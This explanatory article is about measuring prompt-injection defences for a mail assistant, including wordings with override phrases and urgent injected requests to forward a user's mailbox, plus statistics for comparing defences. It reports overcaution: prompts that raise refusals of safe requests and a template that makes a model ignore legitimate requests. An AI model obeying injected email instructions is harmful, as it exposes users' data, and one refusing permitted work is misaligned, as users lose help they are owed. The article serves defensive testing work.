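Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse, without reliably improving their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The average criterion fell from 0.506 with the vague prompts to 0.363 with prompts that included a rule for doubtful cases, while average *d*′ rose from 2.36 to 2.41, which could be chance. These averages correspond to refusing about 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and about 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%. On a benchmark of only unsafe requests, the clearer prompts would have appeared to improve safety by five percentage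 points.

The study measures refusals of unsafe requests, so it doesn't show that warnings against prompt injection work the same way. GPT-4's large gain in *d*′ on SEP suggests that a template can sometimes improve discrimination substantially, perhaps because it marks which text is data. A system prompt about harmful requests doesn't add comparable information about any particular request.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open models on 850 requests each, but tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30. A language model classified the replies, and one human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 replies from those three models. The main contrast is more reliable than these details suggest, because it also appeared in an analysis of only the ten open models and in one that limited all 13 models to the same 28 requests.

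### A fair comparison

A fair test would run every defence with every wording and delimiter, so that no defence is tested on easier combinations than another. For the mail assistant, the five wordings could be a plain request and the same request preceded by neutral filler, with a claim of urgency, with that claim in capitals, or with an override phrase. The three delimiters could be the tool role alone, tags, and a random separator. With four defences, that makes 60 combinations. Running each on 400 emails with an attack and 400 harmless ones would take 48,000 calls, which is practical for an automated test.

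Some combinations of defence and format make no sense to test. StruQ's model, for instance, learned to rely on its own reserved tokens, so removing them would test a version of the defence that nobody offers. Testers should leave such cells empty instead of counting them as failures, and should also report how each defence performs in the format its developers recommend. They should also vary document length, because *LongPIBench* found that defences that work on short inputs let more attacks through as the amount of harmless text grows.

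Each attack needs a harmless counterpart with the same cue. For an urgent request to forward the user's mailbox, this could be an urgent notice that a meeting has moved. A second counterpart should put a harmless request in the user's own message, where the assistant should carry it out. This exposes defences that, like Gemma-2B's template, make a model ignore requests everywhere.

To be tuned equally, every defence should get the same number of candidate versions, the same practice emails and the same rule for picking the best version. That rule has to include utility, or it may select a prompt like TextGrad's. The practice emails should not use the test's attack phrases.

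Trained defences also need to be compared over several training runs. When Chen and colleagues trained five sets of DefensiveTokens for Llama-3.1-8B, attack success on SEP ranged from 1.5% to 4.2%. In their main results, attack success on that test was 2.8% for DefensiveTokens and 1.4% for a version of StruQ. Variation between training runs could explain part of that gap.

Because every defence processes the same emails, the tester can compare results email by email. Let *a* be the number of emails on which only defence A fails, *b* the number on which only defence B fails, and *n* the total. The difference in failure rates is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, and its standard error is

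√(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Suppose 400 attacks are each tried against defences A and B, and 30 succeed against both, 22 only against A and 8 only against B. Attack success is 13.0% for A and 9.5% for B, and the paired 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.8 to 6.2 points. A tester who treated the two sets of results as unrelated would get a wider interval, from about −0.9 to 7.9 points, and might wrongly conclude that there was no evidence of a difference.

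Results from the 15 versions of one email are not independent, so a confidence interval for the average across wordings and delimiters has to treat each email as a single unit. The tester also has to allow for the number of comparisons. If two defences were equally good and the 15 combinations of wording and delimiter were independent, at least one 95% interval for the difference between the defences would exclude zero about 54% of the time. Wider intervals for the individual combinations would prevent many of these false reversals.

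The tester should then rank one defence above another only if it does better under every wording and delimiter, with intervals that support the order. This will often leave some defences unranked. By a similar standard, SEP supports ranking Gemma-2B above GPT-3.5 on separation, because Gemma-2B leads clearly with both wordings, but it doesn't support ranking GPT-3.5 against Llama-2. For pairs that can't be ranked, the report should give separate results for each wording and delimiter instead of an average that depends on the test's mix of them.

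An operator may still have to choose between two unranked defences. Attackers pick their own wording, so for security it makes sense to compare each defence's worst result. For false refusals, the average over the operator's real mail matters more, because people who write harmless emails aren't trying to trigger the defence. If Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 were the only options and separation were all that mattered, an operator comparing worst results would choose GPT-3.5, whose worse score is 55.2% against Llama-2's 29.5%, even if 90% of the questions in a benchmark were neutral.
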